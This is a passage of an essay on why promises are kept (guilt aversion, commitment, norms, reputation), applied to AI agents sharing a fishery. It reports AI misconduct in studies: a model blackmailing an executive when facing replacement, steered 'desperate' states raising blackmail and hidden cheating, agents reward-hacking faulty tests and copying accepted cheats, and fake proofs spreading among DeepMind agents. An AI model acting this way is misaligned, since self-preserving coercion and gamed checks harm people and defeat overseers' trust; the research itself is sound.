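In the final month, the other four fishers catch their 10 tons each whatever the fifth does, so a guilt-averse fifth fisher has nothing to feel guilty about. One who simply dislikes breaking promises may still hold back.

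### Switching partners

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested guilt aversion in 2006 with a two-person game. Player A decides whether to trust player B. If A does, B chooses between "Don't", which gives B $14 and A nothing, and "Roll", which gives B $10 and determines A's payment by a die roll. A gets $12 on five of the six faces and nothing on the other, for an average of $10. In some sessions, B could first send A a message, and many Bs promised to Roll.

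B gains $4 by choosing Don't, which costs A an average of $10. If B thinks A is certain that B will choose Roll, B will do so with any guilt weight above 0.4. If B thinks A sees only an even chance, the weight must exceed 0.8. A promise can therefore be self-fulfilling, because A believes it, B realises this, and B then finds it more unpleasant to let A down.

The results fitted this account. Bs who thought A expected more were more likely to Roll, messages raised those beliefs, and Bs were more trustworthy when they could send messages. But *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) pointed out that a preference for keeping one's word would produce the same pattern. Someone who intends to Roll, for whatever reason, will tend to assume that the other player expects it. The belief would then follow from the intention instead of causing it.

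To separate the two, Vanberg had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs before they knew which of them would make B's choice. (A had no decision in this version.) A computer then gave half of the choosers a new partner. Choosers knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat. Their partners did not know about it, so those who had received a promise expected a Roll just as much after a switch as before it.

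In Vanberg's experiment, choosers who had promised to Roll did so 73% of the time when they still faced the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time when they faced someone who had received the same promise from another student. Choosers thought both kinds of partner expected about the same, so a wish to avoid disappointing others would not by itself explain the difference. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their word for its own sake.

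Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, repeated the switch with 226 students in Rome and got a different result. They used the original game, in which A first decides whether to trust B, and only B can send a message. The table shows the share who chose Roll in each experiment.

| Situation | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser promised, same partner | 73% | 74% |
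| Chooser promised, new partner had a promise from someone else | 54% | 70% |
| Chooser promised, new partner had no promise | 52% | 59% |
| Chooser made no promise, same partner | 52% | 29% |

As guilt aversion predicts, promisers in the Rome experiment treated another person's promise almost like their own and were less generous to partners who had received no promise. But even with those partners, they chose Roll twice as often as people who had promised nothing. Perhaps people who make promises are more generous to begin with. Participants in all of these experiments decided for themselves whether to promise, so a simple comparison of promisers with non-promisers can't separate the effect of promising from differences between people who promise and people who don't.

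Di Bartolomeo and colleagues think the difference between Jena and Rome comes from the messages. Two people who chat can say "I'll Roll if you will", which is closer to an agreement than to a one-sided promise. People may honour an agreement for its own sake but keep a one-sided promise mainly because someone is counting on it. If so, the fishers are more like the students in Jena, because they talk to each other, each gives something up, and each could cheat. But nobody has run the switch with a shared stock, or with five people who all promised each other.

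### Changing the expectation and keeping the promise

Switching partners also separates the person who promised from the person who heard the promise, and people may feel guilty only about expectations they created themselves. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, tested this by keeping pairs together and varying what the recipient could reasonably expect.

Their 280 students played a similar game, in which a chooser could give the recipient up to $12. After the message, and after the recipient had decided to trust the chooser, both learned the chance that the chooser would be able to give anything, which was either five in six or one in six. A recipient who fully believed a promise of $12 would expect $10 on average in the first case and $2 in the second. The choosers then decided how much to give if they could. The promise and the cost of keeping it were the same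 in both cases, and only the recipient's expectation differed.

Choosers who had promised gave $7.08 on average when the recipient expected more, and $6.48 when the recipient expected less. Among choosers who had sent another kind of message or none, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Ederer and Stremitzer call this conditional guilt aversion, meaning that people care about another person's expectations when their own promise supports those expectations.

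The result is good evidence that expectations matter, but other motives may matter a great deal too. A fivefold change in what a trusting recipient could expect changed the average gift by only 60 cents. By the paper's estimate, a little under half of the students showed no guilt aversion. Promisers gave $2.16 more than the others, but that gap combines the effects of guilt, a preference for keeping one's word, and differences between people who promise and people who don't.

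Guilt and a preference for keeping one's word probably both motivate people to keep promises, but researchers still dispute how much each explains. The answer seems to depend on whether the promise was mutual and whether the person who made it is the one who has to keep it.

### Keeping promises to look good

People might also keep promises to look honest to others or to themselves. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak (2025) let pairs of students promise each other an even split of £6 each, when either could instead take £10 and leave their partner nothing. To choose the split, a student had to finish a dull counting task before time ran out. Otherwise, a computer chose one of the two splits at random.

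In some sessions everyone had ample time, so a selfish split was almost certainly deliberate. In others the clock could stop at any moment, which let a promise-breaker blame the computer. Among students who had exchanged promises, 24% broke them when they had no excuse and 51% when they had one. The groups were small (33 and 45 people), but the difference suggests that a fair amount of promise-keeping depends on whether others can tell that a promise was broken deliberately.

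Grubiak also looked for self-deception. Students who wanted to cheat without feeling like cheats could work slowly and hope that the computer would make the selfish choice for them, but they didn't do this. Those who could exchange promises finished in 103 seconds on average, compared with 102 seconds where nobody could talk and 111 where there was no partner to cheat. This is evidence against one way of protecting a self-image, but self-image could still matter, because a student who keeps a promise in order to feel honest has no reason to work slowly either.

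### Guilt as a number

A programmer can put the guilt formula into a reinforcement learner's reward without giving the program any feelings. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a game called Stag Hunt. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, but hares are safer because each hunter can catch one alone. In one version, each earns 40 if both hunt the stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter earns 30 and the stag hunter nothing.

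An agent must estimate what its partner expected to work out whether it has let the partner down. Each agent therefore keeps running estimates of how likely the partner is to hunt the stag and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to do so. It uses these and the payoffs to calculate what the partner expected to earn. If the partner earned less, the program subtracts *θ* times the shortfall from the agent's reward, and the agent learns from the reduced reward.

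Suppose the partner is hunting hares. An agent that hunts the stag gives up 20, but its partner then earns 30 instead of 20. If the agent thinks its partner expected 30, hunting hares adds 10*θ* of guilt, so the stag is the better choice when *θ* is above 2. If it thinks its partner expected 25, *θ* has to exceed 4. If it thinks its partner expected 20 or less, no value of *θ* is enough, for the same reason that guilt doesn't prevent cheating on a lake where everyone expects it.

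Nguyen and colleagues set the weight at 200 in this version. Their agents learned to cooperate from worse starting points than guilt-averse agents that never updated their beliefs about what their partner expected. In another version, the agents had to learn to move around a small grid and catch their prey. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate wherever they started, but the guilt-averse ones learned to hunt the stag together even when they started next to the hares.

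The agents couldn't send messages, so the experiment covers guilt but not promises. Stag Hunt is also easier than the lake, because a hunter whose partner is after the stag does best by joining in, whereas a fisher whose partners are holding back does best by taking more. The lake example shows that the formula can still prevent this if the weight is high enough, but that result was calculated, and a learner would have to discover it by trial and error.

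Adding promises should be simple in principle, since a promise would raise the agent's estimate of what the others expect. But it would also let an agent avoid guilt by announcing a catch of 20 tons, which lowers the others' expectations and is easier than taking less fish. In the ten-round experiments of Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 became more reliable in the common-fund game in much the same way, though nobody had built guilt into it. Nguyen's agents can also escape guilt because they infer what a partner expects partly from their own past conduct. An agent that keeps defecting will conclude that nobody expects any better, and its guilt will fade.

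### Whether guilt survives among the guiltless

If guilt has a high enough weight, the guilty hunter goes after the stag even while its partner takes hares. A partner without guilt can exploit this indefinitely. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, summarises a 2017 model of this problem, in which cooperation failed when agents acted on guilt whether or not their partners did, and thrived when guilt was mutual.

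*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) presents a later version in which several kinds of agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs and tend to copy others with higher payoffs. Guilt is cruder here than in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, because it depends on whether an agent defected and ignores what anyone expected. A guilt-prone agent that defects loses some of its payoff, and some of these agents then switch to cooperating. Some guilt-prone agents feel guilty towards everyone, while others feel guilty only towards partners who would feel guilty themselves, and give up a little payoff to find out who those are.

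When every agent can meet every other, guilt towards everyone dies out, because guiltless defectors exploit it. Selective guilt can survive if checking is cheap. Take a game of ten rounds in which cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2. In a direct contest, selective guilt has the advantage over pure defection if

penalty + 11 × cost of checking < 9

The penalty can be as high as 9 points if checking is free, but only 3.5 if checking uses up half a point. It must also roughly outweigh what an agent gives up by cooperating. Otherwise, agents that feel guilty and carry on defecting do better than those that reform.

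Even then, selective guilt isn't stable. Once it is common, agents that feel guilty towards everyone do slightly better, because they don't spend resources on checking. Once these agents are common, defectors spread, and selective guilt can then displace the defectors. The cycle weakens when agents meet only their neighbours, and guilt towards everyone can survive in clusters where guilt-prone agents mostly deal with each other.

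Developers can choose an agent's disposition, but they sell to users, and the simulated users of Willis and colleagues copied whoever's assistant earned more. This is very close to the copying in these models. People also tend to feel less guilt towards machines than towards each other, so an agent that feels guilty towards everyone could expect many of them to feel less guilt in return.

### Faces and apologies

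Selective guilt requires a way to recognise partners who share it, and the emotions they show might help. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners with cartoon-like faces. Some partners looked happy after both sides cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model, while others showed the reverse.

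Among models from around 2024, cooperation averaged about 55% with the first kind of face and 44% with the second. The newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, relied more on the partner's past play and reputation, and considered faces only in some circumstances. That seems wise, since a regretful face is easy to draw. The experiment changed the happy and regretful expressions together, so it can't isolate the effect of regret.

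Apologies are another possible sign. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running on the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate next.

Whether agents that apologised were more likely to cooperate depended on the model. When Claude Opus 4.8 had supposedly defected against a cooperator, it cooperated next about 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. When both agents running on Mistral Large 3 had supposedly defected, those that apologised cooperated about 49% of the time, and those that didn't cooperated 94% of the time. Mistral also apologised after being exploited, when it had done nothing wrong. In all 30 such cases where the agents knew nothing about earlier rounds, both agents apologised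 and then both defected.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to ordinary human guilt. They apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise, and they then cooperated in at least 96% of cases. After a one-sided defection and an apology, however, GPT-5.5's partner cooperated only 66% of the time and Gemini's only 46%.

The agents chose when to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising changed what they did. An agent that had already decided to cooperate might be more likely to apologise. This doesn't matter to a partner that only wants to predict what the agent will do, but the partner needs to know which model it is dealing with and can't simply treat an apology as evidence of guilt.

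### Emotion-like states inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity, called a vector, for each emotion.

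One of these vectors stands for "guilty". It makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience" and "shame". The vectors also respond to situations that don't name the emotion. The test for guilt was a message from a user who had forgotten their mother's birthday and gone to a party.

Changing the vectors changes what the model does. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that an early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72% and strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero, and also found that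 such vectors change behaviour in models far smaller than Claude. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, the "desperate" vector made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm.

A language model can therefore have an internal state that works like an emotion, at least in its effect on behavior. It is not known whether guilt is one of the states that would make a model keep its promises. Anthropic's blackmail and cheating experiments altered desperation, calm, anger and nervousness, but not guilt. The closest result is that weakening the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, as though the model had lost some hesitation.

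Strengthening guilt might not have the effect a designer wants. In human writing, guilty people make amends, but they also confess, make excuses and hide. A fisher agent with a stronger "guilty" vector might still take 20 tons and then apologize.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood. The model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, but guilt about a promise would depend on the promise still being in the text it can see. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that an emotion in animals reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors alter its output without these changes. If guilt needs these changes to override a strong temptation, a weaker temptation might be enough to override the model's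 version.

Researchers could settle part of this by having some agents promise to take 10 tons and others make no promise, then strengthening or weakening the "guilty" vector while the agents choose how much to fish. If strengthening the vector reduced catches only among agents that had promised, it would be working as a promise-keeping mechanism, whereas if it reduced every agent's catch, it would be closer to general caution.

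### What a designer should build

A penalty without any feeling can have the effect that the guilt formula describes. The experiments with people tested the theory by recording choices and beliefs about expectations, and did not need to measure feelings.

But an agent's owner can set the weight on the guilt penalty to zero, which people can't do with their own guilt, and the other fishers have no way of seeing the change. The penalty also shapes a reinforcement learner only while it is part of the reward, so an agent that keeps learning but is rewarded only for the tons of fish it catches will probably lose its restraint.

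Guilt aversion is also the harder of the two motives to build into an agent. The agent must accurately estimate what each of the others expects, and the others have a reason to exaggerate. A fisher who convincingly claims to have been counting on 15 tons could make a guilt-averse agent cut its own catch. Conditional guilt aversion limits this problem, because the agent would consider only expectations that its own promise supports.

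A preference for keeping one's word requires much less of an agent than guilt does. The agent has to record what it promised and compare that with what it is about to do. The preference works even when partners distrust the agent, and even in the last month of the season. An outsider can check for it by comparing logged announcements with catches, without guessing what anyone believed. Developers could train it into a language model directly, much as some have fine-tuned models on rewards that represent moral preferences.

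A fixed cost for every departure from a promise is too rigid. An agent that has promised to take 10 tons should take less if someone else's overfishing has cut the stock to 80, but the fixed cost would penalize it for doing so. Guilt aversion handles this case well, since taking less than promised disappoints nobody.

An artificial agent should probably start with a preference for keeping its word rather than with guilt, and make promises that allow for changing conditions. A promise to take "a tenth of whatever is in the lake" remains sustainable at any stock, unlike a promise to take "ten tons." The agent could depart from its promise without asking when that leaves the others with more, but would otherwise need their agreement beforehand. It would also need a reason to make useful promises, because an agent penalized only for breaking its word can avoid the penalty by never promising anything.

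## Group identity and shared norms

Group identity means treating the group's outcome as one's own because one counts oneself a member. A fisher who thinks of the five fishers as "us" can hold back without feeling guilty or caring much about promises. Group identity is easy to confuse with commitment and social norms, which talking can also strengthen. Commitment is the sense of being bound by what one has said, while a social norm is a rule that people follow because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same.

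These motives can lead to different catches. In the earlier example with three months left, a fisher who overfished once gained 4 tons, while the other four lost 24 tons between them. Suppose group identity makes the fisher count each ton the others lose as a loss of *w* tons of their own. Overfishing is then worth 4 − 24*w* to the fisher, which is negative once *w* exceeds one sixth. Guilt has the same threshold when the others fully trust the fisher, but unlike group identity, it weakens when they expect cheating. Group identity also works when nobody has promised anything.

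In the last month, restraint no longer helps anyone in the group, so neither group identity nor guilt gives a reason to stop at 10 tons. Commitment still gives a reason to stop there, as does a norm of equal restraint if the others seem likely to follow it.

### Varying how much cooperation helps

In *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) used similar reasoning to separate the effects of group identity from those of commitment. Their experiment, with 441 female undergraduates, varied whether groups could talk and how much a cooperative act helped the group. If talk works by making people care about the group, it should raise cooperation more when cooperating helps the group more. If it works by committing people, its effect should not depend on how much cooperating helps, because they have given their word either way.

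Talking worked equally well whether a member's contribution helped the group a lot or only a little, as the commitment explanation predicts. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland also found more direct evidence that group members made commitments and honoured them. These findings don't rule out group identity as an explanation, since a loyal member might contribute even when it barely helps. But if talking worked mainly by making people care about the group's results, it's hard to see why it would work equally well in both cases.

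Group identity can still produce restraint without any promise. Pavitt cites several studies that link group identity to cooperation, including three experiments that Kramer and Brewer published in 1984. The 172 undergraduate participants worked individually at computers and believed that five other people were drawing on the same stock. The experimenters had invented three of the five, as well as the feedback about the group's behaviour. In the first experiment, some participants thought the study compared residents of their town with people elsewhere, which gave everyone in the group a shared identity. Others thought it compared young people with the elderly, which divided the group. Across the three experiments, participants were most likely to hold back when the shared identity was prominent and the stock was running down.

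Group identity helps to conserve a stock, but it explains little about why people keep promises. The effect may also be small. In *Encouraging cooperation* (2008), participants discussed something unrelated before they faced a dilemma. Sorting people into arbitrary groups created only a little solidarity. Working together on an unrelated task with real consequences did more, and it also raised cooperation with members of the other group, which loyalty to one's own group can't easily explain.

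### The case for norms

Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, compared group identity and norms as explanations of why talking helps people cooperate, and argued for norms. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2015), in *I Cannot Cheat on You after We Talk*, describe how this would work. People in an unfamiliar situation look for cues about which familiar rule applies. Talking draws their attention to a rule, such as sharing equally, and leads each of them to expect the others to follow it.

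Those expectations matter because people's willingness to follow a norm usually depends on whether they expect others to follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, behaviour matches the norm only if people prefer to conform when others do and also believe that others will. Pavitt reports that most participants in public goods experiments match the group's average contribution, and give more or less as it rises or falls. On the lake, one visible 20-ton catch could therefore do more damage by changing what everyone expects than by removing the fish.

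Bicchieri's explanation competes with group identity more than with commitment, since "keep your promises" is itself a norm that talking could bring to mind. It does not easily explain another finding that Pavitt reports, that people who overheard an earlier group's discussion, or received comments from earlier players, cooperated no more than people who heard nothing. They had presumably been reminded of the same rules, but they had not talked with the people they were about to play with, so they had made no commitments and had less reason to expect anything of their own group.

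### Promises to outsiders

If promises depended on a shared identity, they should work badly between members of different groups. *A stranger in a strange land* (Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2024) tested this with 384 students in Rome, randomly assigned to a red or a blue group. The procedure was otherwise close to Vanberg's. Partners chatted, and then half of the choosers were given a new partner. The table shows how often choosers picked Roll, the generous option.

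| Situation | Partner from own group | Partner from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, no mutual promise | 39% | 28% |
| Same partner, mutual promise | 69% | 68% |
| Chooser had exchanged promises with someone else, new partner had not | 50% | 30% |

Talking alone made people more generous but did not remove the favouritism, whereas mutual promises did. The last row helps rule out the possibility that people who exchange promises are simply less biased, because such people strongly favoured their own group when their new partner had received no promise.

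Choosers also seemed to keep promises for different reasons depending on their partner's group. With a partner from their own group, they kept promises made by someone else as often as their own (69% in both cases), which suggests guilt aversion. With a partner from the other group, they kept their own promises 68% of the time but someone else's only 53%, which suggests a preference for keeping their word.

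A randomly assigned colour is a very weak basis for group identity, so in *Beyond Colors*, Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni (2025) repeated the experiment with Italian and international students. Communication alone no longer had a significant effect on generosity, but mutual promises still increased it and reduced favouritism.

Group identity therefore gives little support to the claim that human promises work because of guilt, identity, reputation and shared meaning. It can lead people to show restraint when nobody has promised anything, and it may change their reason for keeping a promise. But promises work about as well between groups as within them, at least among students with a few euros at stake. An artificial agent with no sense of group membership may lack a source of restraint, but not something that promises need in order to work.

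### What might stand in for membership

The easiest substitute for group identity is an assigned persona, such as an instruction telling an agent that it belongs to a fishing village and cares how the village does. Willis and colleagues gave their agents similar collective instructions. But a user who would earn more from a selfish agent can delete the persona. The setting may also matter. In Curvo and colleagues' experiment, most models that emptied the lake kept a shared house liveable. However, the house version also replaced taking fish with removing rubbish, so it can't isolate the effect of being a housemate.

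A developer could instead train its agents to look after one another. But an agent that spares fish for its own company's agents may take more from everyone else, which is the usual drawback of group identity. Outsiders would also have a reason to claim membership. Existing models may have no such loyalty. The payoff gaps that Shi and colleagues found in mixed groups could result from the models' different habits, without any model favouring its own kind.

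Agents with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are copies of one model. Copies may limit their use of a shared resource without any loyalty to each other, because each can predict that the others will choose as it does.

### Five copies on the lake

Suppose all five fishers are copies of one another, and four months remain, including this one. If each takes 20 tons now, the lake is empty and they get nothing more, whereas keeping to the rule would give each of them 40 tons by the end. A fisher that is certain the others will match its choice therefore does best by keeping to the rule, even if it is perfectly selfish and nobody has promised anything.

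The fishers' choices don't have to match perfectly for keeping to the rule to be the better choice. If the others keep to the rule, a fisher gets 40 tons by keeping to it and 44 by breaking it this month. Each additional fisher that breaks it this month reduces every fisher's later catch by 6 tons. Breaking the rule therefore leaves a fisher worse off if, on average, more than two thirds of an additional breach among the others accompanies it. With four other copies, each needs to be only about 17 percentage points more likely to overfish when the first one does.

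The required match grows as other models replace the copies, assuming that the other models' catches are unrelated to what the copies do:

| Copies among the five fishers | How much likelier each other copy must be to overfish when one does |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 percentage points |
| 4 | 22 percentage points |
| 3 | 33 percentage points |
| 2 | 67 percentage points |
| 1 | there is no other copy to match |

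Philosophers disagree about whether a fisher should take 10 tons on the grounds that its four copies will do the same. The fishers choose privately, so one fisher's catch doesn't cause the others'. On one view, the fisher should take 20 tons, which earns 4 tons more than taking 10 whatever the others have decided. On the other view, a fisher that accepts this argument should expect its four copies to have accepted it too, which would leave them all with an empty lake. A developer who decides how all five copies behave can avoid the dispute, because that decision does cause all five catches.

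Even if the reasoning is sound, it does not make agents keep their promises. In the last month, matched copies do best by taking 20 tons each and emptying the lake. If they had promised to leave half the fish for next year's users, being matched would give them no reason to keep that promise.

It also doesn't restrain a newcomer that runs on another model. Suppose four copies each take a tenth of the stock every month, while the newcomer takes a fifth. After four months, the newcomer has about 59 tons and each copy has about 30. The copies would get only 20 tons each by emptying the lake at once, so they still have a reason to hold back, and the newcomer can keep taking twice as much as they do.

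Experiments so far give little sign that language models restrain themselves because they are playing with copies of themselves. Most GovSim groups emptied the lake even though all five agents were copies. GPT-5.2's agents kept choosing the expensive dish in the restaurant game, although five copies that expected to match each other would have ordered the cheap one. An agent can't reason this way unless it knows the others are copies. Having the same weights also doesn't guarantee the same choice, because an agent's choice depends partly on what it has just read.

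### How agents pick up norms from each other

What an agent has read can greatly affect its behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents wrote computer programs. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified, and not to write code just to pass the test. Most of the roughly 20,000 agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

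Of these agents, 7% cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' programs. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Copies with the same weights and the same rule against cheating can behave in opposite ways depending on what one file contains. In a shared fishery, an agent that has just seen a neighbour overfish may no longer be a reliable guide to what its copies will do.

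Vaid's explanation is close to Bicchieri's account of human norms. The record shows agents what others do, and the "accepted" label shows what the group tolerates. To test this, Vaid kept the cheat the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Copying fell from 96% to 68%.

The remaining 68% suggests that approval wasn't the only cause. As Vaid points out, agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every honest program had failed. This part of the effect wouldn't carry over to the lake, where every fisher already knows how to take 20 tons.

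It's also unclear how much the group itself mattered. In most of the experiments, an automatic check assigned the labels, so the approval did not come from teammates. Agents with no teammates cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. This looks more like deference to whoever marks the work than loyalty to a group. Teammates did have some influence, though. All 84 agents copied a cheat when it was recorded as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was recorded as their own earlier attempt.

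Better evidence that cheating can spread between agents comes from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which nothing was marked as accepted. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

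The habit did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The bad example seems to have influenced agents mainly while they could still read it. Fishers that keep a record of past catches could read it every month.

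A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Which models copy cheats may depend on the setting. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports something similar in a group of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents searched the library for useful techniques, found the fraudulent proofs and used the same trick.

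Agents can pick up good norms as well as bad ones. In a team where the cheat had no label, an honest agent's warning in the chat reduced cheating from 54 to 18 cases out of 84. Warnings were much less effective when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. In another experiment, a note in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

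Warnings might therefore do less in GovSim, where agents talk only after each harvest. If a fisher takes too much and keeps the fish, the others may conclude that overfishing is accepted. An agent that follows the norms around it might keep a promise to take 10 tons while the others keep theirs, then break it after one of them takes 20 without penalty.

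## Reputation and penalties that follow the promiser

The penalty for taking 20 tons could come from whoever the cheat deals with next, if they hear what it did, rather than from the other fishers on the lake.

Reputation can work within one repeated game or across several. Within one game, fishers who share a lake meet every month, remember who overfished and can respond. Across games, a record of conduct follows a fisher to other lakes, where nobody saw the breach. People there can turn the cheat away without taking any fish from the first lake, so the penalty doesn't harm the fishers who kept their word.

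A promiser who cares only about its own payoff will keep a promise if

gain from breaking it ≤ *p* × *n* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance that others learn of the breach, *n* is the number of other relationships it would affect, and *v* is the value the promiser would lose in each.

With three months left, a fisher gained 4 tons by overfishing once. Suppose this fisher also works on five other lakes and would lose 2 tons on each if news of the breach got out, which has a 50% chance of happening. The expected loss is 0.5 × 5 × 2 = 5 tons, so the fisher does better by keeping the promise. With only three other lakes, the expected loss is 3 tons, so the fisher gains by overfishing.

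In the last month, overfishing gains 10 tons, so the same fisher would need at least ten other lakes for a record to deter it. But a record can work even then, unlike guilt or group identity, because the fisher still has to deal with people elsewhere.

### Starting again under a new name

Once caught, a fisher that can change its name can either keep the old one and lose *n* × *v*, or drop it and start again as a newcomer. It will choose the smaller loss, so it never loses more than it would by starting again. If starting again means losing 3 tons, the expected loss in the example falls from 5 tons to 1.5, which is less than the 4 tons gained by breaking the promise. Adding more lakes makes no difference. With a 50% chance of discovery, the loss from starting again has to be at least 8 tons to offset that gain.

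Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how easily replaced names affect a whole community. Players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is using it.

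If players can't change their names, they can sustain full cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who followed this rule last time, and defecting against everyone else. But if players can freely take new names, a player can defect, collect a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer with whom everybody cooperates.

The players can fix this by making newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player often defects, so nobody wants to become a newcomer again. Genuine newcomers are treated the same way, although they have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the community earns about 5% less than it would under full cooperation, and if a fifth leave, about 11% less. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population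 where players occasionally make mistakes.

On the lake, a newcomer might take 8 tons a month instead of 10 for its first four months, giving up the necessary 8 tons in total. This could be a heavy burden for software agents. An honest operator who starts a fresh agent for every job would have to make this sacrifice each time, unless the agent could show that it belonged to an operator with a good record.

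Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps poor ones out. They preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers." A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym for each community and never issues a replacement, so people can't escape their record. To protect their privacy, the intermediary uses a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, which lets it certify a pseudonym without learning which one it is.

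### Dennett's invulnerable robot

Daniel Dennett once challenged students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, and not as a stand-in for an owner. Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, a WIRED article adapted from the book *Possible Minds*, argued that the trouble with such robots is that they are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". The argument has these steps:

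1. A promise is credible only if breaking it would bring the promiser a penalty that hurts.
2. The penalties for a robot would be confinement or dismantling.
3. Confinement hardly bothers a robot, unless its designers give it a craving for freedom that it can't switch off.
4. Dismantling doesn't kill a robot if its software survives.
5. So a robot can't make a credible promise.

The first step of Dennett's argument is too strong. The students in Vanberg's experiment kept most of their promises even though the game had no penalty for breaking them. A promiser that prefers to keep its word can be credible if others have good evidence of that preference. Dennett's argument is better read as applying only to promisers whose dispositions nobody can check. For now, that includes most artificial agents that meet as strangers.

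The list of penalties also leaves out being kept from a goal. Putting a robot that wants fish in a cell penalizes it even if it doesn't mind the cell, because it can't fish from there. Dennett doubted that designers could stop a cunning machine from disabling a craving they had installed, but an agent that chooses whatever gets it the most fish has no reason to stop wanting fish, since it would then catch fewer. Its owner might still change what it wants.

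Backups matter less than Dennett suggested. He compared an agent with a backup to a person who could dive off a high bridge on Saturday because Friday's copy would be switched on the next day. The copy would get its body back, but not any money it had forfeited, and if it returned under the same name, it would have the same record. A backup therefore protects a promise-breaker's reputation only if the copy can pass as someone new, which is the problem Friedman and Resnick studied.

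### Deposits, operators and courts

A deposit works even if a fisher can abandon its name, because the money stays behind. Suppose each fisher deposits the value of 5 tons and loses it if caught overfishing. If discovery is certain, the deposit exceeds the 4 tons a fisher could gain by overfishing with three months left. To deter overfishing in the final month, when the gain is 10 tons, the deposit must be worth more than 10 tons, or more than 20 if the chance of discovery is only 50%.

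Somebody has to hold the deposit and decide whether the fisher broke its promise. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback, since people online often distrusted central authorities. *Tempting the Agent* points out that a larger deposit makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive, which can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. A deposit also makes the promise binding, as a contract does, so a kept promise doesn't show that promising itself affects the agent.

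Making the operator liable has the same limitation. Dennett proposed licensing and bonding the operators of AI systems, much as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. Operators have property and legal names, so they would have reason to choose agents that keep agreements and to monitor them. This addresses the practical worry well, provided someone can find the operator. But the promise then depends on the operator's vulnerability to penalties, whereas Dennett had asked for a robot that could sign for itself.

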